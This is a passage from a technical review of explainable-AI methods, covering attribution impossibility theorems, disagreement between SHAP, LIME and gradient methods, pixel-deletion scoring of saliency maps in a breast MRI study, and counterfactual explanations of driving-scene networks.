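The proof assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and that at least part of the baseline lies outside the region the user is asking about. Both conditions are easy to satisfy. If the baseline is the training data, one example outside the region is enough to meet the second condition. An all-black baseline image usually meets it too, because it is far from most photographs.

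The more important assumption is that the class of possible models is broad enough to include ones with the two behaviours in question near the input and straight pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks meet this condition because they compute piecewise linear functions, and a large enough network can reproduce any such function. If the user knew that the model was a straight line, B, C and D would be ruled out and an attribution of 1 could only mean a slope of 1. Limiting how steep the model can be doesn't solve the problem.

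The gradient does separate the models in the table, because it is the slope at the input. Bilodeau and colleagues present this as a task on which this simpler method is reliable and SHAP and Integrated Gradients aren't. But the gradient is reliable only for small enough changes to the input. How small depends on the model, since a model can be flat at the input and have a bump very close by.

Trained networks may not be worst cases, so Bilodeau and colleagues also analyze a family of very simple models, f(x) = axⁿ − x, where a comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. For a suitable baseline, between a quarter and a half of the time, the attribution at x = 1 has the opposite sign to the slope there. For example, suppose a = 1, n = 2, and the baseline values average 0 while their squares average 0.6. The output at x = 1 is 0 and the average output over the baseline is 0.6,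 so the attribution is −0.6, although the slope is +1.

### Tests on trained networks

They also tested trained networks on five sets of tabular data, including credit approvals and the origins of wines, and three sets of small images. For each set they trained ten networks from different random starts and picked 20 test examples. They wanted to know whether raising a feature raises the output, and whether the output is unusually sensitive to that feature. To find the correct answers, they moved one feature at a time up and down by as much as a tenth of its range and recorded the output. Then they checked whether the answers could have been predicted from the attributions.

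SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every experiment, although the networks were 80 to 100 per cent accurate on the classification tasks. The gradient, SmoothGrad, and LIME (which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input) did much better on some of the tabular data. On images, every method performed about as well as guessing.

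The failure on the first question comes partly from the rule used to interpret the attributions. Bilodeau and colleagues predicted that raising a feature would raise the output if its attribution was above some threshold. But for a linear model, SHAP and Integrated Gradients multiply the feature's slope by the difference between its value and the baseline, which is negative when the value is below the baseline. In the model f(x) = 2x with a baseline of 0, an input of −1 gets an attribution of −2, although raising x raises the output. One of the baselines for Integrated Gradients was the average of each feature, so many values lay below it, and the rule would have failed even on a linear model. This can't happen when the baseline is each feature's minimum, and Integrated Gradients generally did better there, though often still close to guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues defend the rule on the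 grounds that published work uses attributions this way. That makes the experiment a fair test of common practice, though it is harsher as a test of the methods themselves.

The image results are also weaker evidence than they seem, because each feature was a single pixel and hardly anybody reads a saliency map one pixel at a time.

### Asking the model directly

They advise defining the task precisely and then running the model on the inputs that the task is about. To find out whether a feature matters within some range, the user can draw random values for it from that range and see whether the output changes.

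Suppose that the output can't change faster than the feature does, that the feature can increase by up to 0.05, and that a change of 0.01 in the output would matter. If the output does change by 0.01 somewhere in the range, it must differ from its original value over at least a fifth of the range, because the feature has to move at least 0.01 to produce that change. Testing eleven random values of the feature would then miss the change less than 10 per cent of the time. The number of runs needed rises steeply when several features can change together. For ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that similar reliability takes about 20,000 runs. The guarantee also depends on knowing how fast the model's output can change, which people rarely know for a large network.

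Lusvarghi and Gozalvez followed the same approach when they deleted objects from PlanT's list to find out which ones changed the plan.

### Dividing credit

Another reply is that attributions were never meant to predict small changes. Model B's output is 1 higher at the input than at the baseline, and its single feature accounts for the whole difference, so 1 is the correct attribution if the goal is to divide credit. The theorem does not apply to this use, though with several features there may be more than one reasonable division, as min(x₁, x₂) shows.

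Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, show that a user may learn very little from a correct division of credit. They start with all models of a given kind that would give the observed prediction, then keep only those that would also give the observed explanation. The explanation is informative if this second step rules out some pattern of predictions on other inputs. This is a weak requirement, because ruling out a pattern in a tiny region around the input is enough.

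SHAP still fails to meet this standard for decision trees of unlimited depth, even when the model just adds up one such tree per feature. In that case, SHAP recovers exactly what each tree contributes compared with its average, but a deep tree's output can change abruptly anywhere, so its contribution at one input guarantees nothing about its contribution at another. Gradients fail in the same way for differentiable functions in general, even if their steepness is limited, because the slope can change as soon as the input does. Explaining more inputs doesn't help either, as long as their number is finite.

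Both methods become informative once the user knows that the model is simple enough. Limiting the depth of the tree is enough for SHAP. For gradients, the limits must cover how steep the function is and how fast its slope can change. Günther and colleagues therefore suggest supplying such a guarantee along with the explanation. They don't conclude that explanations are useless without one, since someone exploring data or debugging code can tolerate an occasional wrong conclusion, but they think that a patient or a court can't. Their definition requires certainty, and they leave open whether many explanations together could show that some models are unlikely without ruling them out.

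### When methods disagree

In practice, people tend to run several methods and compare the results. The six-method comparison cited in the first section comes from Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They first interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all thought the raw numbers from different methods weren't comparable. They counted methods as disagreeing when the top features, their order, or their signs differed.

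Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into measures and applied them to LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods. One network used only seven input features to predict the scores given to defendants by COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to estimate the risk of reoffending. Yet for 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two methods' feature rankings were negatively correlated for several defendants, so features near the top of one ranking tended to be near the bottom of the other.

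Disagreement was worse for text. Most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in news items. For photographs, agreement depended on whether the methods scored regions or single pixels. The rankings from LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored regions, had a correlation of 0.90, while those from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

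The researchers then showed pairs of COMPAS explanations to 25 people, about half from universities and half from industry, and asked which they would rely on. When the explanations disagreed, people chose KernelSHAP 66.7 per cent of the time when it was an option, and gradient times input 7.0 per cent. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent it was. Another third were that the explanation matched the person's intuition, a basis that favours plausible explanations. People's preference for KernelSHAP was not based on evidence that it answers questions about recourse, and the theorem shows that it has no advantage over guessing on those questions.

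Fourteen participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Half had a personal rule of thumb, and about a third had no way to resolve them. One wrote, "I hope research community can provide some guidance".

### Eight methods as straight-line fits

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, explain much of the disagreement. They prove that eight popular methods all do the same thing, which is to approximate the network with a linear model g around the input:

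g* = arg min over g of the average of ℓ(f, g) over altered copies of x

The loss ℓ measures how badly the linear model g matches the network f. The methods differ in how they alter the input, which Han and colleagues call the neighbourhood, and in whether g has to match the network's outputs or its slopes.

| Method | How it alters the input | What it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | adds vanishingly small noise | slopes |
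| SmoothGrad | adds larger noise | slopes |
| C-LIME, a variant of LIME | adds larger noise | outputs |
| Gradient times input | scales the whole input by a factor close to 1 | slopes |
| Integrated Gradients | scales the whole input by a factor between 0 and 1 | slopes |
| Occlusion | sets one feature at a time to zero | outputs |
| LIME | sets random groups of features to zero | outputs |
| KernelSHAP | sets random groups to zero, with Shapley's weights | outputs |

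For model B, the gradient at x = 1 is −2 and Integrated Gradients gives 1. The gradient is the best straight-line fit at the input, and Integrated Gradients is the best fit over the interval from 0 to 1. On COMPAS, Krishna and colleagues found that the gradient agreed with SmoothGrad and that gradient times input agreed with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. The table shows why, since the first pair adds noise and the second scales the input. Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation don't fit the scheme.

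Han and colleagues derive a "no free lunch" theorem from this. However well a linear explanation fits the network in one neighbourhood, there is always another where its error is at least as large as the gap between the network and the closest linear model. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that their own result is stronger in one respect, because it shows that a complete and linear method can fail in the same neighbourhood the user asked about.

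The choice of neighbourhood affects tests of explanations as well as the explanations themselves, so whoever designs a test can determine which method does best by choosing how to alter the input. Han and colleagues trained a network to predict life expectancy from 20 facts about a country, then altered the features that each method had ranked as least important. If a ranking is good, this should barely change the output. When they set those features to zero, the best methods were the five in the table that scale features or set them to zero. When they added noise instead, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best.

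They suggest choosing a method by whether it recovers the weights of a linear network. For continuous features, the three methods that add noise do so, and the other five return each weight multiplied by the feature's value. This rule is sensible for a user who wants to know how much the output changes as each feature changes, but it assumes that this is the user's question. A user who wants to divide credit for the output among the features would prefer the multiplied version, which is exactly what each feature adds to the output.

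### Retraining the model

So far the model has stayed fixed. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) consider what happens when someone trains it again. Suppose retraining a steering network produces a second one that drives equally well, but one relies mainly on the lane line and the other on the kerb. The line and kerb usually appear together, so the training data give little reason to prefer either. Strongly correlated features like these are called collinear.

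The theorem concerns rankings of features by their overall importance, such as the average size of their SHAP values across a dataset. It uses three terms in its own sense:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the model's attributions do. This takes the attributions as given, whether or not they reflect how the model works.
- It is stable if it stays the same for every model that the training could produce.
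- It is complete if it decides every pair of features, with no ties. This has nothing to do with the completeness of SHAP.

If two equally good models rank a pair of features in opposite orders, no ranking of the features can be faithful, stable and complete. For example, one network may rely more on the lane line and another more on the kerb. A complete ranking has to put one of them first, say the lane line. If the ranking is also stable, it stays the same for both networks, so it isn't faithful to the one that relies more on the kerb. Caraker and colleagues checked the argument in Lean, a program that verifies proofs.

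They also measured how often the order flips. On each of 77 public datasets, they trained 20 models, each a set of decision trees, that differed only in their random seed. In 68 per cent of the datasets, at least one pair of correlated features changed places in more than a tenth of the models. In a simulation of loan decisions, the main reason given to 43 per cent of rejected applicants depended on which of 25 models the lender used.

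Collinearity alone isn't enough to cause this, though the paper's subtitle suggests it is. In loan data from Lending Club, three pairs of features were correlated, but none of the pairs was unstable. An applicant's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age mattered about three times as much, so every model could rank it higher. The proof requires models that rank two features in different orders. Caraker and colleagues show that such models must exist when the two features are interchangeable in the data and the training treats them alike, which is a stricter condition than correlation.

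Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem is about models that behave differently but get the same attributions. The two steering networks predict equally well but get different attributions, and each set may be right about its own network. Querying a model directly solves the problem in the theorem, but it wouldn't help with the steering networks, because they really do respond differently when the kerb disappears.

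Caraker and colleagues' remedy is to average the attributions over about 25 retrained models and report a tie, rather than a ranking, when two features are too close to separate. This suits a researcher who wants to know which measurements predict a disease. But a rejected applicant needs to know about the one model that made the decision, and the average may not describe that model.

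## Scoring saliency maps by removing pixels: a breast MRI study

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend answering questions about a model by running it on altered inputs. The most common way to score a saliency map also uses altered inputs. A researcher removes the pixels that the map ranks highest, a few at a time, and records how the network's output changes. If the map ranks the most important pixels highest, the output should fall quickly.

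The score also depends on what replaces the removed pixels. In a breast MRI study from September 2026, several well-known saliency methods scored hardly better than a random ranking with one replacement, but all of them scored clearly better than random with another.

### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) proposed the two standard scores, deletion and insertion, in *RISE*. They wanted a test that didn't rely on boxes people had drawn around objects, because a network may recognise a car partly by the road beneath it.

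The deletion score for one image takes five steps:

1. Rank the pixels by their value in the saliency map, highest first.
2. Replace the top few per cent with a fixed value, such as black.
3. Run the network on the altered image and record the probability of the class.
4. Replace the next few per cent and run the network again, until no original pixels are left.
5. Plot the probability against the share of pixels removed, and take the area under the curve.

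A small area is good because it means the probability fell early. Insertion instead starts from an image with all the pixels removed and restores them in the same order, so a large area is good.

Deletion removes pixels cumulatively, so it can detect features that substitute for each other, which Kim and Canny's one-at-a-time test would miss. If a network can steer by either a lane line or a kerb, the curve stays flat when one is removed and drops only when both are gone.

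Petsiuk and colleagues replaced missing pixels differently for each score. For insertion, they restored pixels onto a heavily blurred copy of the image, because the network might classify an oval patch of photograph on a plain canvas as a balloon. For deletion, they replaced pixels with a constant value, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. Both reasons are sensible, and both imply that the network responds to the replacement as well as to the loss of the original pixels.

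An invented example shows how much this can matter. A network gives a photograph the label "gull" with probability 0.9. The photograph has four regions, with bright sky and the gull's head in the top half and the gull's wing and water in the bottom half. One saliency map ranks them sky, head, wing, water, and the other ranks them head, sky, wing, water. The table gives the probability of "gull" after each removal.

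| Regions removed | Sky first, black | Head first, black | Sky first, blur | Head first, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Area under the curve | 0.275 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.375 |

Each region is a quarter of the image, so the area is a quarter of the sum of the five probabilities, with the first and last halved. For the sky-first map with black, that is 0.25 × (0.45 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.05) = 0.275.

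The sky-first map scores better when the removed pixels are blackened, but the head-first map scores better when they are blurred. Blackening the sky puts a large dark block where there was light, while blurring it changes little because it was already smooth. Blurring the head wipes out the beak and the eye. Blackening gives the better comparison if the network has learned that gulls appear against bright skies, and blurring does if the dark block merely disrupts the network's output, but the scores can't show which is the case.

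### Four ways to remove part of a scan

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, ran these tests on a network that sorts breast MRI scans into three classes: no lesion, benign and malignant. They used 1,022 scans of single breasts from the public part of the ODELIA Breast MRI Challenge and kept 116 for testing. In the network, one transformer cuts each slice of the three-dimensional scan into patches, and a second combines the slices. The network classified 57 per cent of the test scans correctly and found 53 per cent of the malignant cases.

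The study compares seven saliency methods. Two use only attention weights: last-layer attention, and attention rollout, which combines the weights of all layers to estimate how information travels from the patches to the output. The other five use the gradient of a class score: Grad-CAM, its variant HiResCAM, and three methods that weight attention by gradients (Grad-SAM, GMAR and Gradient Attention Rollout).

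Poolpol and colleagues removed the patches in steps of 5 per cent, in four ways. In three of them, they replaced the patches with a black far darker than anything in the test scans, an equally extreme white, or the darkest value in the scan itself. The fourth, attention masking, blocks the patches inside the transformer's attention computation instead of replacing them, so the rest of the network receives nothing from them. The table gives deletion scores for four of the gradient-based methods. Lower scores are better.

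| Order of removal | Black | Darkest value in scan | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, all the scores are within 0.012 of each other, and HiResCAM does slightly worse than the random order. The scores are close to one third, the average confidence of a three-class network that can't tell the classes apart. The first few black patches probably disabled the network, wherever they were placed. With attention masking, removing patches at random left the confidence much higher, and all the methods clearly beat the random order.

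Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking of methods depends strongly on how the patches are removed, but their results support a narrower claim. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout take the top two places in all four columns. They swap places, but the gap is never more than 0.010 and their 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap each time. Since both methods were applied to the same scans, a paired comparison might still find a real difference, but the study doesn't report one. The choice of replacement had a much larger effect on how far the methods were from random.

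The lower rankings are less certain because the paper reports two deletion scores for GMAR with attention masking, 0.412 in one table and about 0.445 in another. The first score would put it just ahead of HiResCAM, and the second would put it behind.

Which method scores best also depends slightly on the choice of summary. Over the whole curve with attention masking, the top two tie at 0.336. Over the first 30 per cent of removals, which test only the highest-ranked patches, Gradient Attention Rollout leads with 0.110 against 0.117 (lower is better). On insertion, Grad-CAM leads with 0.637 against 0.621 (higher is better). These intervals overlap too.

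### Which class, and how large a region

The class that the maps were about made a bigger difference. An attention map is the same for every class, whereas Grad-CAM produces separate maps for "malignant" and "benign". A deletion test tracks the confidence in one class, so a map made for that class has an advantage. To compare the two kinds fairly, Poolpol and colleagues made a version of each gradient-based method that isn't tied to a class by averaging its maps over the three classes. They used absolute gradients so that evidence for one class would not cancel evidence against another.

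Grad-CAM's deletion score then rose from 0.336 to 0.475, moving it from joint first to last and not far from the random order's 0.512. Gradient Attention Rollout rose to 0.409, about the same as the two attention methods at 0.407 and 0.413. Both shifts are well outside the methods' confidence intervals, and they suggest that much of the apparent advantage of gradient-based methods came from being given the class that the test would track. Averaging may also have damaged the maps, and Poolpol and colleagues don't claim it is the best way to make them class-neutral.

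They name two more choices that can affect a score, although they didn't vary either. One is the size of the regions. If the gull photograph were divided into only two regions, its top and bottom halves, the sky and the head would be in the same region and the two maps would tie.

The other choice is whether to track the class that the network predicted or the correct one. The network's accuracy is 57 per cent, so the two differ for about 50 of the 116 test scans. Suppose the network classifies a malignant scan as benign because of a smooth bright patch. If the test tracks "benign", removing the patch lowers the curve, and a map that highlights the patch scores well. If the test tracks "malignant", removing the patch raises the curve, and the same map scores badly because it correctly highlights the cause of the error.

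For transformers, Poolpol and colleagues favour attention masking. They want class-specific maps compared only with one another, and saliency maps tested quantitatively before anyone interprets them clinically. In the malignant scan they show, every class-specific map highlights the lesion, so a radiologist would have little reason to prefer one, but the methods' average deletion scores ranged from 0.336 to about 0.447.

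One argument for attention masking is that it separates the methods more clearly, but that doesn't show that it ranks them correctly. A better argument is that it adds no strange pixels to the image. Convolutional networks can't use it because they need a value for every pixel. The study also covers only one network and one task, and the methods might rank differently on a more accurate network.

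### Retraining after removal

Researchers had long known that blanking out pixels can make a network fail. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect on ImageNet photographs in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in each photograph, a trained network's accuracy fell from about 77 per cent to 0.5 per cent. But a new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.5 per cent. The altered photographs still contained most of the information, and the first network had failed because it had never seen such images.

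Their fix, Remove and Retrain (ROAR), adds a training step. For each saliency method, they made a map for every training and test image and replaced the top-ranked pixels with the average colour. They then trained new networks from scratch on the altered images and measured their accuracy. A sharp fall in accuracy meant that the method had found informative pixels. They repeated this with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent of the pixels removed, and trained five networks each time.

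The best-known methods did badly. On three sets of photographs, removing the pixels chosen by the gradient, Integrated Gradients or Guided Backpropagation hurt accuracy no more than removing random pixels, and often less. SmoothGrad didn't improve the results, but two variants of it did far better than random. One squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and the other takes their variance.

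However, ROAR no longer tests the network that the maps explain, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. According to *GANMEX* (2020), ROAR indicates how well a method finds the key features of the dataset. Suppose a network steers only by the lane line, and a map correctly marks only that line. When the line is removed, a new network can learn to steer by the kerb. Accuracy then stays high, so the correct map gets a poor score.

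Hooker and colleagues reply that if accuracy does fall, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. They also expect accuracy to drop suddenly once all the redundant features are removed. This makes a good ROAR score more meaningful than a bad one, but even a good score can have another explanation.

### The shape of the hole

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found that a retrained network can learn from where pixels were removed. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good map marks the object, and the test blanks it out. The retrained network can still answer perfectly from the position of the blank area, so the map appears to have marked nothing important.

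They measured this effect on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained a network on only the pattern of removed pixels, without any colours. Its accuracy reached almost 80 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for a network given the full photographs.

Their remedy, Remove and Debias (ROAD), hides the holes by filling each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours:

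x = (1/6) × (sum of the 4 direct neighbours) + (1/12) × (sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours) + noise

When neighbouring pixels are missing too, the method has to solve the equations for all of them together. The noise keeps a network from detecting filled pixels by the exact formula used to fill them.

Rong and colleagues checked the remedy by running the test in two directions, removing either the most important or the least important pixels first. A method that ranks pixels well should do well in both. With a fixed fill colour and retraining, the two tests' rankings of eight saliency methods were unrelated (correlation −0.01). With the new filling, the correlation rose to 0.61, and rankings with and without retraining also agreed closely, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two directions. ROAD therefore omits retraining, which cut the time to evaluate one method from 65 minutes to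 33 seconds.

This tests the original network again, but it measures how that network responds when parts of the image are smoothed over. The sky in the gull image would hardly change, much as with blur. Agreement between the two directions shows that the test is more consistent, but it doesn't show that the test's ranking is correct.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that both tests give better scores to blurry maps. Blurring a saliency map before scoring it improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81, even though blurring uses no information about the network and so can't add any to the map.

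The likely reason is that blurred maps remove pixels in solid blocks. Song and colleagues show the effect of blocks with photographs of birds. A retrained network still reached 71 per cent accuracy after they removed half the pixels at random, but only 28 per cent after they removed a randomly placed rectangle of the same total area. ROAR would therefore rate the rectangle as a much better explanation, even though neither selection of pixels was based on a network.

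This casts doubt on the success of the two SmoothGrad variants in 2018. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these variants tended to remove whole objects, while the unsuccessful methods removed scattered pixels, but they couldn't explain why. The variants may have scored well because they found what the network uses, or because of the shape of what they removed. Song and colleagues advise researchers to report how blurry each method's maps are alongside its score.

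### Do people do better with high-scoring maps?

A deletion score measures how removing pixels affects the network, so a map could score well and still be useless to the person looking at it. *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared LIME, Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation using questionnaires, people's performance on a task and seven mathematical scores. Each of the 166 participants, all graduates in information or communication technology, saw maps from only one method.

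In each of 12 rounds, participants saw three photographs from one ImageNet class with their saliency maps. They estimated how often the network classified images from that class correctly, then predicted which of six more photographs it would get right.

| | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in estimated accuracy, in percentage points | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
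| Wrong judgements about single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Deletion score (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Insertion score (higher is better) | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |

People who saw Grad-CAM maps estimated the network's accuracy best. Their estimates for single photographs were significantly better than the LIME group's, but not significantly better than the Guided Backpropagation group's. The three groups reported about the same trust and satisfaction. Guided Backpropagation came first on four of the seven mathematical scores, including deletion, but last on insertion. Petsiuk and colleagues designed deletion and insertion as a pair, yet the two gave different rankings, and only insertion matched the participants' results in placing Grad-CAM first.

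The differences between groups are small compared with the error rates. Guessing would give 50 per cent wrong judgements on single photographs, and even the Grad-CAM group got 37 per cent wrong. Every group saw maps, so the experiment can't show that any of the methods helped. The way the maps were displayed may also have affected the results. Grad-CAM's colours lay over a clearly visible photograph, LIME's photograph was faint, and Guided Backpropagation's map had no photograph behind it, although the original always appeared just above the map.

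Kares and colleagues also looked within each group for links between a map's scores and the participants' estimates. Better deletion scores went with better estimates for Guided Backpropagation and LIME, but better insertion scores went with worse estimates for LIME. The number of participants makes these links look like stronger evidence than they are. Everyone in a group saw the same 12 classes, so each link is based on 12 sets of maps, and the statistical model accounted for differences between people but not between classes. A class that is easy to judge for some other reason could produce such a link.

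The breast MRI study concludes that mathematical scores can't replace studies with people, and its results support this. It also suggests, with reservations, that Guided Backpropagation may suit audits where faithfulness matters most. That advice is risky because, in some tests, the method's maps hardly changed when every weight in the network was random.

### "Why a dog?" and "why a dog and not a cat?"

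To predict whether a network will classify a photograph correctly, people need some idea of what it might confuse the object with. A deletion score tracks only one class and doesn't measure the alternatives. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Saliency Maps* that the choice of score should depend on the question.

Suppose a network gives a photograph a probability of 0.8 for dog and 0.15 for cat. Removing the fur lowers dog to 0.4 and cat to 0.05, because both animals have fur. Removing the snout lowers dog only to 0.5 but raises cat to 0.4. The fur is the better answer to "why a dog?", because removing it lowers the probability of dog more. But if the question is "why a dog and not a cat?", the snout is the better answer, because removing it cuts dog's lead over cat from 0.65 to 0.1, compared with 0.35 for the fur.

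Elisha and colleagues sort such questions by whether they include an alternative and whether they concern a single class or a group of classes. They propose four scores, each of which is the area under a curve as black replaces the top-ranked pixels in steps of 10 per cent. Higher scores are better.

| Score | Example question | What the curve tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive Contrastivity Score (CCS) | Why a husky and not a Shih-tzu? | the gap between the two classes' probabilities |
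| Class Group Contrastivity (CGC) | Why a husky and not another dog? | half the fall for "husky" plus half the average rise for the other dogs |
| Pointwise Group Score (PGS) | Why a dog? | the average fall over all the dog classes |
| Contrastive Group Score (CGS) | Why a dog and not a cat? | half the average fall for dogs plus half the average rise for cats |

The maps have to change, as well as how they are scored. To explain "husky and not Shih-tzu", Elisha and colleagues replaced the usual target, the "husky" score, with the "husky" score minus the "Shih-tzu" score. For a group of classes, they used the sum of the classes' scores. Most gradient-based methods can use these targets with little modification.

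They tested existing methods on four networks and three sets of photographs. Iterated Integrated Attributions (IIA), which extends Integrated Gradients to a network's internal layers, came first on all four scores in every case. IIA's CCS was 25.1 for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, compared with 22.6 for Grad-CAM and 13.5 for Integrated Gradients. Replacing pixels with blur or noise instead of black gave similar trends.

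The argument for separate scores is convincing, but these scores have problems. For CCS, the map is supposed to mark the evidence for the losing class, so removing that evidence should keep the winner ahead. Suppose the network gives "husky" 0.9 and "Shih-tzu" 0.05, and the map marks only a blank wall. Removing the wall leaves a gap of about 0.85 between the two classes, so a map that marks no evidence gets nearly the best possible score.

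The reported PGS values go up to 46.6, but the average fall can't exceed 0.2, or 20 per cent, because every group has at least five classes and their probabilities can't add up to more than 1. Either the values are on some other scale or the calculation differed from the published formula. Elisha and colleagues conclude from the high PGS and CGS values that groups are easier to explain than single classes, but scores with such different formulas can't be compared in that way.

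The results also give little evidence that a method can answer one question well and another badly. On ResNet-50, the five methods ranked in the same order under all four scores on all three sets of photographs. IIA ranked only third under CDROP, an older contrastive score. Elisha and colleagues take this as a sign that CDROP is flawed, though three of the four researchers had also helped develop IIA.

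## Altered driving scenes that change the car's decision

Blacking out parts of a photograph can show how much a network depends on them, but the resulting images don't look like real streets. A counterfactual explanation can instead be a realistic picture, altered just enough to change the network's decision. *STEEX* (Jacob, Zablocki and colleagues, 2022) produces such pictures for crowded streets, and *OCTET* (Zemni, Chen and colleagues, 2023) can also move objects. With both methods, what the explanation shows depends largely on which changes the method and its user allow.

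The networks being explained each take a single photograph from BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 driving images, and output whether a manoeuvre such as moving forward or turning left is possible. They don't control a car. They learned this task from a further 20,000 scenes labelled with the permitted actions.

### Searching through a generator's pictures

The simplest way to find a counterfactual is to adjust the pixels in small steps until the decision flips. With photographs, this usually produces an adversarial example, an image whose changes are too faint to see but still flip the decision. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, point out that counterfactuals and adversarial examples are formally equivalent, since both are small changes to the input that alter the decision. The two differ in whether the change means anything to a person.

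Jacob and colleagues therefore search only among pictures that a generator can draw. A generator is a network that turns lists of numbers, called a latent code, into a realistic image. STEEX works in four steps:

1. A segmentation network labels every pixel as one of 20 classes, such as road, car or building. The labels form the layout S.
2. An encoder describes the appearance of each class in its own list of numbers. Together these lists are the code z₀ of the original scene.
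3. The generator G redraws the scene from S and the code.
4. The search adjusts the code until the decision flips. The layout and all the networks stay fixed.

The search solves

arg min over z of L_decision(M(G(S, z)), y) + λ L_dist(z₀, z)

where M is the network to be explained and y is the opposite decision. The first term is the negative logarithm of the probability that M gives to y, so it falls from 2.3 to 0.1 as that probability rises from 0.1 to 0.9. The second term adds up the squared differences between the new code and the original one, which keeps the scene similar. The coefficient λ sets the balance between them, and Jacob and colleagues used 0.3.

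This is close to the 2017 formula in the first section, except that it measures distance between codes instead of inputs. When Jacob and colleagues removed the distance term for a network that recognises smiles, the share of altered portraits that a face-recognition network matched to the original person fell from 98 to 65 per cent.

On street scenes, STEEX mostly changed the colour of traffic lights and the brake lights of cars ahead. In one scene it turned the traffic light green and the brake lights off, so it was unclear whether both changes were needed to flip the decision. The user can find out by letting the search alter only some classes of object. When only the traffic light could change, the decision still flipped to "move forward", although a stopped car was blocking the way. When only the buildings could change, green or red gleams on their walls could also flip the decision.

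Jacob and colleagues also tested their method in a case where they partly knew the right answer. They used three networks that judge whether a face is young, one trained on only the top of the portrait, one on the middle and one on the bottom. Of the three, the top network's counterfactuals changed the hair and hats most, the middle network's changed the nose, glasses and eyes most, and the bottom network's changed the neck and clothes most. This is good evidence that the counterfactuals depend on what each network uses, at least when the networks differ this much.

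### Moving a car or painting a line

STEEX can't show whether the position of a car matters, because it keeps the scene's layout fixed. It also has one code for all the cars in a scene, so it tends to restyle every car even when only one affects the decision.

OCTET uses a generator that builds a scene from 40 "blobs", which it learned to associate with parts of the scene without any labels. Each blob has five spatial numbers (two for its centre, and one each for size, shape and rotation) and a list of numbers for its style. The search can move a blob, restyle it, or remove it by bringing its size to zero or below. The objective has the same two terms as before, but the distance is now

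L_dist = Σₖ (|φₖ − φₖ⁰| + |ψₖ − ψₖ⁰|)

where φₖ holds the spatial numbers of blob k, ψₖ holds its style, the superscript 0 marks the original scene, and the bars add up absolute differences.

Measuring changes to a scene by their absolute values instead of their squares can alter which changes the explanation shows. Suppose that moving a car by an amount a and dimming its brake lights by an amount b flips the decision once 2a + b reaches 2. Minimizing the sum of squares gives a = 0.8 and b = 0.4, so the picture shows both changes, while minimizing the sum of absolute values gives a = 1 and b = 0, so only the car moves. Zemni and colleagues chose absolute values because they wanted few changes, which are easier to read. But a picture in which only the car moves doesn't show that the brake lights are irrelevant to the decision.

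The user can also restrict the search to position, style or chosen blobs. In one scene, the network's decision was that the car could go left. With no restriction, OCTET flipped this to "cannot" by moving the cars parked on the left closer. When the user let it change only a yellow car, it moved that car to the left. When the user let it change only the road, it painted a double line. All three pictures are valid counterfactuals for the same network, photograph and flip. "Because there is no double line" and "because the yellow car is far enough away" answer different questions, which the user set by restricting what could change.

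Restricting the search can also reveal unexpected influences on the network's decision. In another scene, the car ahead seemed to have its brake lights on, but the network did not output "stop". It would have done so if that car had been closer with clearer brake lights, or if a second vehicle had also been braking. Zemni and colleagues had not expected the second vehicle's effect and suggest investigating it.

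### Forty people and a planted flaw

Zemni and colleagues then tested whether such pictures help people understand a network. They deliberately trained a flawed network to output whether the car can turn right. Another car on either side of the road could affect its decision, even though only obstacles on the right should.

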